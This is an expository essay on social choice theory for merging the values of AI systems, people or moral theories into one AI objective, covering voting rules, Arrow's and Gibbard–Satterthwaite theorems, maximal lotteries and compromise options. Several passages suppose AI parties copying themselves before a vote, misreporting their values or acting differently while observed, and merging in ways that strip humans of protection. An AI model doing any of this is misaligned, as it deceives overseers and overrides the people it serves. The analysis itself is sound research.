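# Combining the values of several AI systems by vote: compromise options, missing second choices and the random-dictator rule

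## Parties, options and a single objective

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' separate views into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority voting in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951. The theory is usually applied to elections, juries and committees, but it is also relevant to combining several sets of values into a single objective for one AI to pursue. The values may belong to people, AI systems or moral theories.

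A *party* is anyone or anything whose values count. The parties choose among *options*. An option here is usually an objective for an AI, or the world that an AI with that objective would bring about. A rule for combining values takes what each party reports about the options and returns one option, or sometimes a set of options with a probability for each.

Such a rule is not always needed. Diners who disagree about where to eat can split up and go to two restaurants. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider a similar approach for AI, building several systems for several groups. They note that this may fail because a national government may want one system for all its citizens, or because systems with competing goals may come into conflict. Where either reason applies, the parties must share one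 objective.

### Three settings

The most speculative setting is a merger between AI systems, which Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared with a merger between companies. Two companies that could gain from cooperating can trade, but they then bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because one side knows something the other does not. Merging saves some of these costs but adds agency costs, the running expense of getting managers and staff to act for the owners. Dai suggested that AI systems could merge without agency costs. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, check during construction that it would do so, and hand over all their information and assets. If that works, a whole society of AIs might merge into one.

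A later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the same laws kept the peace for both. The post argues that AIs that can merge don't need laws among themselves, so there may be no shared laws to protect humans.

In another setting, one AI serves a whole population. The most ambitious version is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. A superintelligent AI would work out what humankind would want if people were as clever as the AI, and act on that. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that this is a social choice procedure, although people writing about it had barely discussed social choice theory. In a more modest version, chatbot companies ask people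 to compare pairs of answers and then train the model on the comparisons. When those people disagree, the training merges their preferences in a way that Conitzer and colleagues criticize as opaque.

The parties can also be moral views that one person finds plausible. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe Kira, who has to choose one dish for dinner from pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to a view on which only human welfare matters, which permits only the pie; 30% to one that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, which permits only the linguine; 10% to one that counts all animals, which permits only the curry; and 20% to an absolute prohibition on pork, which permits either the linguine or the curry.

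*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares moral theories to voters, and each theory's ordering of the options to a voter's preferences. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, a person believes some theories more than others, so each theory's vote is weighted in proportion to its probability. Second, some theories only rank the options while others come closer to measuring how much better one option is than another, whereas social choice theorists generally assume that all voters provide the same kind of information.

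### Questions that come before any rule

Baum divides the design of such a system into standing (whose values are included), measurement (how the designers identify those values) and aggregation (how the values combine). A voting rule deals only with aggregation.

The choice of who has standing can affect how a self-driving car behaves. A car that learns its driving style from its passengers gives standing only to them. It may then drive fast, which suits the passengers but exposes everyone to the pollution. Baum cites a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile between different ways of programming such cars, which is a lot over a worldwide fleet. Whether to give future generations standing raises the same issue on a far larger scale, since they could vastly outnumber the living.

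AI parties add a difficulty because anyone with the software can copy an AI many times. If every copy counts as a party, the copies can outvote everyone else, but if none counts, the designers have disenfranchised a majority because it is a majority, which Baum compares to apartheid South Africa. In a merger between AI systems, the problem would be practical as well as moral, because a system has a reason to copy itself before the vote if each party gets one vote. Conitzer and colleagues mention a property called *false-name-proofness*, which holds when nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts, the human form of this tactic.

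People's values are also hard to measure. If an environmentalist drives fast, an AI that watches her drive will conclude that she values speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will conclude that she values clean air. Either conclusion could be defended as her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The rates ran from −6% a year, at which later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains don't matter at all, and much of the spread seems to come from the method of measurement. Baum suggests that the values of AI parties might be easier to measure if one could read them from source code. That is more plausible for hand-written programs than for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

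Baum objects to letting the AI settle all these questions, because a procedure needs some answer about whose values count and how to measure them before it can start. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The outcome of a vote also depends on which options are on the list, and a party that cannot change the voting rule may still be able to change the list. Conitzer and colleagues observe that the options for a chatbot could be all possible settings of the network's parameters, which no human could survey; a few candidate answers to one question; or probability distributions over answers.

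### A compromise or the right answer

People who disagree may want a rule to work out who is right or to find a compromise. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, illustrates the difference with three couples. Alice and Bob would both like to see a film, but they disagree about whether the cinema is open. Alice believes it is, and Bob believes it isn't. Their opinions are evidence, so an AI that already knows the cinema is closed has no reason to give Alice's opinion any weight. Carla and Dan want to go on holiday together, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. Neither is mistaken, so they need a compromise. Emma and Fred disagree about whether they have a moral duty to give their holiday money to charity. If there is a fact about that, their disagreement resembles Alice and Bob's. But nobody can check the answer directly, and Emma and Fred, like Carla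 and Dan, need a decision both can accept.

Robinson argues that moral disagreement does not by itself determine how we should respond to it. One could treat the opinions as evidence, look for a compromise between them, or apply some moral theory and largely ignore the disagreement. Believing in moral facts does not settle the choice either, since seeking a compromise may still be sensible.

The difference matters when judging a rule. The best-known argument that voting finds the truth is Condorcet's jury theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, it assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the voters err independently. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three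 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each voter is worse than a coin toss, though, a bigger group is more likely to be wrong. The theorem doesn't apply when Carla and Dan disagree about the holiday, because that question has no correct answer. Drawing a name from a hat is a natural way to settle it fairly, though it would be a poor way to find out whether the cinema is open.

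Kira's case doesn't fit neatly into either category. She wants the right answer, and so Robinson classifies methods that put probabilities on moral theories as truth-seeking. MacAskill and colleagues instead describe the task as finding the best compromise between the theories. The same arithmetic can serve both aims, but a fault that makes a rule unsuitable for one may be harmless for the other.

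### Rankings, utilities and the missing common unit

The simplest report a party can give is a ranking, such as skiing first, snorkelling second and staying at home third. This doesn't show whether the party likes snorkelling almost as much as skiing or barely more than staying at home. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, calls a numerical scale *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and *cardinal* if the differences between them are too.

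The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure how much more a party likes one option than another. Suppose Carla can choose between snorkelling for certain and a gamble that yields skiing with probability *p* and staying at home otherwise. If she prefers snorkelling when *p* is below 70% and is indifferent at 70%, then snorkelling is 0.7 on a scale where skiing is 1 and staying at home is 0. Such a number is called a *utility*. It measures how good an option is to a party, on a scale such that the party ranks gambles by their average utility.

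The test also works for some moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe a utilitarian theory on which saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two others. On that theory, the step from saving nobody to saving one equals the step from saving one to saving two. But the method needs a party whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, and not every party qualifies. As MacAskill and colleagues read it, Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. A party like this can supply only a ranking.

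Some critics, including Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, held that these utilities only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed. The objection is much weaker for rules that produce a gamble as their outcome, because the parties' attitudes to gambles are then exactly what one needs to know.

Comparing one party with another is harder. The gamble test doesn't fix the zero or the unit of each party's scale, because if *u* represents a party's preferences, then so does *ku* + *c* for any positive number *k* and any number *c*. Suppose Carla gives skiing 3 and snorkelling 1, while Dan gives skiing 0 and snorkelling 1. Skiing has the higher total, 3 to 2. If we multiply Dan's numbers by ten, he would still make the same choices, including between gambles, but snorkelling would win by 11 to 3. Without a common unit, the option with the highest total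 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Harsanyi thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utility. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert usually has some idea which friend would enjoy it most. He argued that people's tastes differ for reasons, such as genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws connect those causes to utility in everybody, one can estimate another person's utility from that person's circumstances. The estimate may be wrong, but it is still meaningful. He allowed that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether the admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

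This argument assumes that all the parties share a psychology. Human beings plausibly do, but two AI systems of different design may not, and moral theories have no psychology. Newberry and Ord see no obvious way to compare how wrong eating pork is on a theory that forbids it absolutely with how wrong the alternatives are on a theory that weighs welfare. Baum raises a similar difficulty about people. If one person would never permit heavy pollution and another would never restrict anyone's driving, an AI might measure both views as infinitely strong, in opposite directions. Capping their strength would allow a decision, but it would misrepresent both people's views.

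One response is to assign every party the same scale, with 1 for its best option and 0 for its worst. Newberry and Ord describe the aim as giving each theory an equal say. But equal numbers need not mean equal satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a modest person who is content with cheap food to someone satisfied only by caviar, and questions whether it is fair to treat the two as equally well off once each has what they want. A 0-to-1 scale is a convenient way to record each party's own attitudes, but adding the scores across parties requires a further decision about fairness.

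### Lotteries, Pareto improvements and strategyproof rules

A *lottery* is a set of options with a probability attached to each. For example, Carla and Dan might flip a coin and ski if it lands heads or snorkel if it lands tails. A party values a lottery at its average utility, so if Carla's scale gives skiing 1 and snorkelling 0, the coin flip is worth 0.5 to her. Language models already use a kind of lottery when they choose their words partly at random, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may count against always giving the same answer to a controversial question.

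A *Pareto improvement* is a change that at least one party prefers and no party opposes. If Carla prefers the hotel by the lake and Dan does not care which hotel they stay in, then switching to the lake hotel is a Pareto improvement. Each party compares the two options only for itself, so no common unit is needed, which makes the idea especially useful where utilities are hard to compare.

Even unanimity can be misleading, however, if it rests on beliefs that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. A coin flip with known odds avoids this problem, but it may arise in a choice between AI designs if each party expects the design to turn out in its own favour.

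A rule is *strategyproof* if no party can gain by misreporting its preferences. Conitzer and colleagues show how a rule can fail this test. Three people rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, and the rule takes the average. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0 instead of 3, she lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to her true rating. She would gain nothing by lying if the rule took the median, the middle of the three ratings, because it is 6 either way. Misreporting is a real risk when the parties are people or AI systems that can anticipate the rule. The risk mostly disappears when the parties are moral theories that Kira is weighing, because theories don't act strategically, although Kira can still deceive herself about their verdicts.

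### Three parties and four options

In a small example that illustrates the various rules, three parties with equal weight have to agree on an objective for one AI. Party 1's favourite objective is A, party 2's is B and party 3's is C. A fourth objective, D, is nobody's favourite. Each party gives its favourite utility 1, its third option 0.1 and its last option 0. D has the same utility, *d*, for all three.

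| Party | Ranking, best first | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | A, D, B, C | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | *d* |
| Party 2 | B, D, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | *d* |
| Party 3 | C, D, A, B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | *d* |

Every party ranks D directly below its own favourite, which makes D a *common second choice*. Its value to each party depends on *d*. At *d* = 0.8, each party is indifferent between D for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of its favourite and a 20% chance of its last option. At *d* = 0.2, the gamble needs only a 20% chance of the favourite to match D, and D is hardly better than the party's third option. The rankings are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat them the same.

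The short version of the example leaves out D. Party 1 then ranks A, B, C; party 2 ranks B, C, A; and party 3 ranks C, A, B. Condorcet used this pattern to show that majority preferences can form a cycle.

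## Choosing an objective by ranked vote

Under *plurality rule*, the simplest voting method, every party names one option and the option with the most votes wins. In the running example, A, B and C get one vote each and D gets none, so the three favourites tie.

*Instant runoff* uses whole rankings. It removes the option with the fewest first places, passes those votes on to each supporter's next choice, and repeats until one option has a majority. D has no first places, so the rule removes it first. A, B and C then tie, so the winner depends on which one the tie-break removes. If it removes C, party 3's vote passes to A, which beats B by 2 to 1. If it removes A, B wins, and if it removes B, C wins.

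The *Borda count*, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives each option points according to its place in each party's ranking. With four options, first place gets 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0. D gets 2 points from each party, for a total of 6. A gets 3 from party 1, 0 from party 2 and 1 from party 3, for a total of 4. B and C also total 4 each, so D wins.

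D also wins if the parties vote on the options two at a time. Parties 2 and 3 prefer it to A, parties 1 and 3 prefer it to B, and parties 1 and 2 prefer it to C. An option that beats every other option in this way is a *Condorcet winner*, and a rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one satisfies the *Condorcet criterion*.

None of these methods is right for every value of *d*. Plurality and instant runoff reject D even at *d* = 0.99, when it is almost as good for each party as its own favourite. At *d* = 0.2 all three parties would rather pick A, B or C at random, because an equal draw is worth (1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.37, to each of them, but the Borda count and the head-to-head votes still choose D.

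Without D there is no common second choice, and the majority preferences form a cycle. Parties 1 and 3 prefer A to B, parties 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and parties 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The Borda count is also tied, with 3 points for each option. An AI that always switched to whatever a majority preferred would go from A to C, then to B, then back to A. If it held the votes in sequence and kept each winner, whoever set the order could choose the objective. C wins if A faces B first and the winner faces C, but A wins if B faces C first and the winner faces A.

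### What the list of options can do

Even when there is no circle, the Borda count and the Condorcet criterion can disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four options, here renamed W, X, Y and Z.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 5 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 7 | X, Z, Y, W |
| 6 | Y, X, Z, W |

W wins under plurality rule with 8 votes, although 13 of the 21 voters rank it last. Y is the Condorcet winner, with majorities of 13 to 8 over W, 11 to 10 over X and 14 to 7 over Z. The Borda count picks X with 44 points, against 38 for Y, 24 for W and 20 for Z. X wins because the Borda count takes the size of each majority into account, and X loses to Y by only one vote but does much better than Y against Z. Borda and Condorcet argued about such cases in the eighteenth century, and voting theorists still disagree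 about them.

Z affects the result more than it should, given that every voter prefers X to Z. If all the voters moved Z to the bottom of their rankings and changed nothing else, Y would have 45 Borda points and X 44. Y would then win instead of X, even though no voter had changed which of the two they preferred.

A party that can add to the list can exploit this. Suppose party 1 in the running example proposes three slight variations on A, each a little worse than the one before, and every party ranks them directly below A. There are now seven options, and a first place is worth 6 points. A gets 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 points and D gets 2 + 5 + 5 = 12, so party 1's favourite wins. Near-copies of an objective are easy to write, so this is a practical worry for any AI that would follow a Borda count. In *Voting Theory Introduction*, the AI alignment researcher Garrabrant (2022) lists *clone independence*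 among the main criteria for a voting rule: replacing a group of near-copies with a single option should not affect the other options' chances. Instant runoff and some Condorcet methods meet this criterion. In the example, D still beats each of the other six options head to head, so any Condorcet method would choose it.

Condorcet methods have a different flaw. In some elections, a voter causes their favourite to lose by ranking it first, when it would have won if they had stayed at home. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* lists this among several known conflicts between the Condorcet criterion and other desirable properties. An AI system considering a merger might therefore do better by leaving its values out of the vote.

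### Arrow's theorem

Since each rule so far has some defect, it is natural to look for a better one. Arrow asked instead which properties a rule could have at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form. The rule takes a ranking from each party, with ties allowed, and should satisfy all of these:

- *Unrestricted domain*: it gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
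- *Social ordering*: the result is itself a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every party strictly prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no party whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others report.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the result ranks any two options depends only on how the parties rank those two.

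Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of parties, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails the second, as the circle shows. The Borda count fails the last, because the order of X and Y depended on where the voters ranked Z.

The theorem applies to an AI system whose designers give it a rule for combining the parties' rankings before they know what the parties will want. The system uses the rule to produce its own ranking of all possible outcomes, then pursues the best one it can reach. Whatever the rule, it will break one of the five conditions for some combination of the parties' values.

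A designer can still give up one of these conditions. Giving up unrestricted domain can work if, for example, the parties disagree only about how cautious an AI should be, and each likes a setting less the further it is from its own ideal. The middle party's ideal then beats every other setting, so no circle arises. But this is safe only if the designer knows in advance that the disagreement will have this shape, and disagreements about what an AI should ultimately aim for probably won't. Giving up social ordering matters less if the AI needs only one objective, but if that objective later turns out to be unattainable, there is no agreed ranking and the AI needs another vote. Giving up the last condition makes the result depend on who draws up the list of options.

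The theorem also assumes that the parties supply only rankings. It doesn't apply to a rule that adds up their utilities, but adding them is a problem because the utilities have no common unit. Arrow showed that every ranked rule can fail, but he didn't show that failures are common. If the parties have a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet method may serve them well.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

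Arrow assumed that the parties reported their rankings truthfully. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently studied when a party could gain by misreporting.

In the circle without D, suppose plurality rule breaks ties in alphabetical order. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the tie, which is party 2's worst outcome. If party 2 votes for C instead of its real favourite, B, then C wins by 2 votes to 1. Party 2 prefers C to A, so it benefits from voting dishonestly.

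The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this also happens under rules other than plurality. It covers rules that accept any combination of rankings and always return exactly one option, without using chance. If at least three options could each win under some set of reports, the only such rule that is strategyproof, meaning that no party can ever gain by misreporting, is a dictatorship, in which one particular party always gets its favourite among the options that can win.

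Using ratings instead of rankings does not avoid the problem, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers procedures in which the parties report numbers or anything else. An AI built to follow a vote among three or more objectives will therefore sometimes reward a party for lying about its values, unless the designers let one party decide the outcome.

How much false reporting matters depends on who the parties are. Millions of people who know little about each other's votes would find it hard to gain by misreporting their preferences, but a few AI systems that know each other's objectives could work out which false report helps them most. If the AI combining the parties' values infers them from behaviour, a party may have a reason to behave differently while that AI is observing it.

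The theorem does not cover every case. With two options, majority vote is strategyproof. So is taking the median when the options lie on a line and each party prefers whatever is closer to its own ideal, which is why the dishonest chatbot rater could not gain by lying when the median was used. Rules that use chance can also be strategyproof, but Gibbard showed in 1977 that the choice of such rules is very limited.

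### Maximal lotteries

A lottery can also deal with the circle. Even when no option beats all the others, there is a lottery over the options that no other lottery beats. A simple game defines precisely what it means for one lottery to beat another.

A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options, defined by an imaginary game between two players. Each player secretly chooses an option, and may do so at random. The parties then vote between the two options, and each player scores the votes for its own option minus the votes for the other. Choosing with the probabilities of a maximal lottery guarantees a player an average score of at least zero, whatever the opponent does. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed using maximal lotteries as a voting rule in the 1960s, and the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn later made them better known.

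In the circle, each option beats one rival and loses to the other, both by a single vote, so the game has the same structure as rock, paper, scissors. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C one third each. When D is added, a player who picks D beats anyone who picks something else, so the maximal lottery chooses D for certain. It chooses any Condorcet winner for certain in the same way.

If the majorities differ in size, the probabilities differ too. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* gives an example in which 4 voters rank the options A, B, C, 3 rank them B, C, A, and 5 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 votes, C beats A by 4, and B beats C by 2. In a circle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery gives A one sixth, B one third and C one half. A gets half of B's probability even though more voters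 rank it first, so these probabilities don't measure each option's support.

The maximal lottery resolves some of the earlier conflicts. It is the only rule based solely on rankings that meets the Condorcet criterion, is independent of clones and is *consistent*, meaning that if two separate groups of voters would each get the same lottery, the combined group gets it too. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, 2025) proposes training language models towards such lotteries instead of using the standard method.

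However, the rule still uses only rankings, so at *d* = 0.2 it chooses D with certainty although every party would prefer an equal draw between A, B and C. Garrabrant has proposed an extension, *maximal lottery-lotteries*, in which every possible lottery is also an option and the parties compare lotteries by average utility. At *d* = 0.2, D then loses to the equal draw by 3 votes to none. At *d* = 0.8, D beats every lottery over A, B and C, because the parties' utilities from any such lottery add up to 1.1 and so no two parties can both get more than 0.8.

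For values of *d* in between, majority votes over lotteries can go round in circles too. At *d* = 0.45, every party prefers D to the equal draw. But parties 1 and 2 would outvote party 3 to replace D with a lottery that gives A a 47% chance and B a 53% chance, which is worth more than 0.5 to each of them and less than 0.05 to party 3. Party 3 could then tempt one of them away with another lottery that leaves out the other, and so on. Because there are infinitely many lotteries, the usual proof that such a game has a solution doesn't apply.

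Garrabrant could not prove that a maximal lottery-lottery always exists. *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, by the pseudonymous lorxus, offers an existence proof for a modified version that judges lotteries by the geometric mean of the parties' utilities. That mean multiplies the utilities together, so it is zero if any party gets zero. The modification can also change the outcome, because Garrabrant's original version gives a majority whatever it wants if its members all want the same thing.

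### A majority that barely cares

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg uses that last point to object to a whole class of AI designs. Suppose a very powerful AI works out what billions of people would want on reflection, then picks an outcome by any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion. Suppose also that 51% of these people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That outcome beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI must bring it about, even though the majority barely cares, and no matter how much the victims suffer. Garrabrant's weaker version of the criterion, which requires a winner to beat every lottery too, gives the same result, because the majority also prefers its favourite to any lottery.

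Elections have long used majority rule without the majority oppressing the minority every time a group reaches 51%. Cederborg's explanation is that voters elect people to offices with limited powers, and nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly oppress 49% of the population without sacrifice or risk. Suppose each member of the majority gives persecution a utility of 1, leaving the minority alone 0.99, and civil war 0. If persecution carries a 2% risk of civil war, its average utility drops to 0.98 and the majority votes against it. Ballots don't record how strongly the minority objects, but the risk that it will resist still affects how the majority votes. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk, and the majority would no longer have this reason to hold back.

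In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley describes a pluralist kind of democracy whose institutions give people with different beliefs veto points, so that no group can override the others. A voting rule that directly sets the objective of an all-powerful AI has no such veto points.

One reply is that real majorities are rarely so uniform. To test this, suppose that 51 of 100 people mildly want the AI to harm the other 49, but care more about whether the AI puts its spare resources into space travel or medicine, and disagree about which it should choose. The 49 care only about not being harmed.

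| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 26 | harm and space; no harm and space; harm and medicine; no harm and medicine |
| 25 | harm and medicine; no harm and medicine; harm and space; no harm and space |
| 49 | either option without harm; either option with harm |

"Harm and space" beats "no harm and space" by 51 to 49, as before. But it loses to "no harm and medicine" by 74 to 26, because the 25 who want medicine side with the minority. Every option now loses to some other option, so there is no Condorcet winner and the criterion no longer requires the AI to harm anyone. The maximal lottery gives "no harm and space" a probability of 48/51, "no harm and medicine" 2/51, and "harm and space" 1/51. The disagreement within the majority has therefore reduced the chance of harm from 100% to about 2%.

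So the reply is somewhat persuasive, especially when the majority barely cares about the harm, since its members will then give it up for almost anything else. But the majority must also care more about its disagreement over space and medicine than about the harm. If all 51 ranked both harmful options above both harmless ones, harm and space would again be the Condorcet winner despite that disagreement. The minority must also be large enough for its votes to change the result. Suppose 99 people mildly want to harm one person, and 60 of them favour space and 39 medicine. Harm and space then beats every other option, because the victim's vote can't turn the 39 into a majority.

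The reply also depends on what human populations are like. Cederborg suggests that solid majorities could matter more once an AI extrapolates people's values and acts on them, especially if many people want to share the majority's values as an end in itself. Other kinds of party can be uniform from the start, such as the copies an AI might make of itself before a vote, or a moral theory. If Kira gave 51% probability to a single theory, a weighted vote that met the Condorcet criterion would follow that theory every time, even when its preferred option was only trivially better by that theory and gravely wrong by all her others.

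Dropping the Condorcet criterion doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If 51% of voters put the same option first, it wins under plurality rule and instant runoff too. The voting theorist Green-Armytage defines a *mutual majority criterion*, which requires that if a majority ranks some set of options above all the rest, the winner comes from that set. Instant runoff and several Condorcet methods meet this criterion, but the Borda count doesn't.

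The Borda count can therefore protect a minority, but not reliably. Suppose the options are to harm the minority, tolerate it or favour it. The 51 rank them in that order and the 49 in reverse. Harm gets 102 points, tolerance 100 and favour 98, so harm wins. Now add a slightly worse form of tolerance, which everyone ranks directly below the first. Tolerance wins with 200 points to harm's 153, but only because somebody put a fourth option on the list. Felsenthal (2010) counts it as a paradox of voting that a rule can pass over an option an absolute majority ranks first, yet in this example the minority is protected only because the Borda count can do so.

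Another remedy is to remove the majority's certainty of winning. Cederborg considers a design in which representatives of each person negotiate on the assumption that chance will settle the vote. A majority that barely cared about hurting the 49% would then back down at once, because the minority would have a 49% chance of imposing its own favourite outcome, whatever the majority wanted. Even a small minority would get some concessions, but Cederborg argues that the design also rewards people who want to hurt others.

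## When no option is everyone's second choice

If the parties cannot all have their favourites, giving each of them its second choice is an obvious compromise, but it fails in four ways. All four follow from the definition of a common second choice and don't depend on any experiment. The compromise, which is D in the running example, seems fair because everyone gives up one place, and it requires only a ranking from each party.

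### Four problems with a common second choice

Often no option is everyone's second choice. Without D, party 1's second choice is B, party 2's is C and party 3's is A. Reordering the lower places would not help, because each option is somebody's favourite and so cannot be everyone's second choice. Even with more options, agreement on second place is rare unless the parties' values are related. If three parties ranked four options at random, they would all put the same option second only one time in 16. With ten parties and ten options, the chance would be one in a billion.

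A common second choice can also be worse for everyone than a random draw. The parties could instead use the *random-dictator rule*, which picks one of them at random and adopts its favourite. If every party names its true favourite, the resulting lottery is called the *benchmark lottery*. Here it gives A, B and C equal chances and is worth about 0.367 to each party. At *d* = 0.8, D is worth more than twice as much to everyone, but at *d* = 0.2 all three parties prefer the lottery.

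A *compromise option* is one that is at least as good for every party as the benchmark lottery, and better for some. D is a compromise option if *d* is above 0.367.

In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) study a smaller version of the problem, in which two partners choose a restaurant. One ranks Italian first, English second and Chinese third, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each gives their favourite utility 1 and their last choice 0, so a coin flip between the favourites is worth 0.5 to each. Börgers and Postl want the highest total utility, so with equal weights they favour the English restaurant whenever its utilities to the two partners add up to more than 1. This test is weaker than the one for a compromise option, which both partners must prefer to the coin flip. If the English restaurant is worth 0.9 to one partner and 0.2 to the other, the total is 1.1, but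 the second partner would rather flip the coin. Adding the utilities also requires a common unit for both partners, while comparing each partner's utility with the coin flip does not.

It is hard to get the partners to reveal these utilities. Suppose they report them, go to the English restaurant if the reports total more than 1, and otherwise flip the coin. One partner values the English restaurant at 0.6 and thinks the other's report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Reporting honestly gives her 0.56 on average, but reporting 1 gives her 0.6. If she valued it at 0.4, reporting honestly would give her 0.46 and reporting 0 would give her 0.5. She gains by exaggerating in both cases. Börgers and Postl prove that no rule can always maximize the total and also make honesty the best policy for both partners, if their utilities are private, independent and can take any value between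 0 and 1. But in their numerical results, the best rules that do make honesty the best policy lose surprisingly little of the total.

Whether an option comes second also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose somebody adds a near-copy of each favourite, so that party 1 ranks A, A′, D, party 2 ranks B, B′, D, and party 3 ranks C, C′, D. D is now third for everyone. Even if only party 1 adds a near-copy, its second choice becomes A′ while the others' is still D. The parties could agree to ignore near-copies, but then somebody would have to decide how similar two objectives must be to count as one.

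Near-copies also arise without anyone adding them. An AI that compares all the worlds it could bring about has so many options that its second choice will usually differ only trivially from its favourite. Suppose three AI systems have to divide 999 identical star systems, and each cares only about how many it gets. Each AI's first choice is to get all 999 and its second is to get 998, so no division is the second choice of all three. An equal division gives each of them 333, and each AI prefers 222,111 of the 500,500 possible divisions to it. The equal division could still be an excellent compromise. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share of the total, the equal division is worth about 0.58 to each, against 0.33 for the benchmark lottery.

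If the options vary continuously, there is no second choice. For example, when the options include lotteries, party 1 prefers a 99.9% chance of A to a 99% chance, and a 99.99% chance to either, so no option ranks directly below A.

Being everyone's second choice is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good compromise. An option is a good compromise if each party prefers it to what would happen without it. If the alternative were worth 0 to every party, D would be worth accepting even at *d* = 0.2.

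### Moving down the rankings

Voting theorists have developed more flexible versions of the idea. These rules count how many parties rank each option first, then in their top two, then in their top three, and stop when an option has enough supporters. Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver (2019), in *Compromise Rules Revisited*, describe this as a trade-off between the quantity and the quality of an option's support, where quality means how high the supporters rank it. The rules differ mainly in the quota, the number of supporters an option needs.

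*Bucklin voting*, named after James W. Bucklin, sets the quota at more than half. According to *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (2011), Grand Junction, Colorado, used it from 1909 to 1922. Between 1910 and 1917, many other American cities adopted a variant that let voters leave out options they disapproved of. Under that variant, all the options may fall short of a majority.

The *majoritarian compromise*, which the economist Murat Sertel proposed in 1986, is very similar to Bucklin voting. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) defines the two rules so that support from exactly half the parties is enough for the majoritarian compromise but not for Bucklin voting. With three parties, both rules require two supporters. If several options reach the required support at the same time, the majoritarian compromise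 picks the one with the most supporters. *Fallback bargaining*, which Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour introduced in 2001, requires every party's support.

The table shows the number of supporters of each option in the running example.

| Places counted | With D | Without D |
|---|---|---|
| First | A 1, B 1, C 1, D 0 | A 1, B 1, C 1 |
| First two | A 1, B 1, C 1, D 3 | A 2, B 2, C 2 |
| First three | A 2, B 2, C 2, D 3 | A 3, B 3, C 3 |

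With D on the list, all three rules stop at second place and choose D. Without D, Bucklin voting and the majoritarian compromise still stop at second place, where every option has two supporters. Fallback bargaining continues to third place, where every option has three supporters. All three rules therefore end in a three-way tie, and if the tie is broken at random, the result is the benchmark lottery.

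These rules don't need a common second choice, and they still work when the near-copies A′, B′ and C′ are on the list. In that case, D has three supporters once third choices are counted, and no other option has more than one. Fallback bargaining would also select the equal division of the star systems, because any other division gives some AI fewer than 333.

However, these rules use only rankings, so they choose D at *d* = 0.2 just as they do at *d* = 0.8. Fallback bargaining would divide the star systems equally even if each AI's utility were the square of its share. An equal division would then be worth 0.11 to each AI, and all three would prefer the lottery, which would still be worth 0.33.

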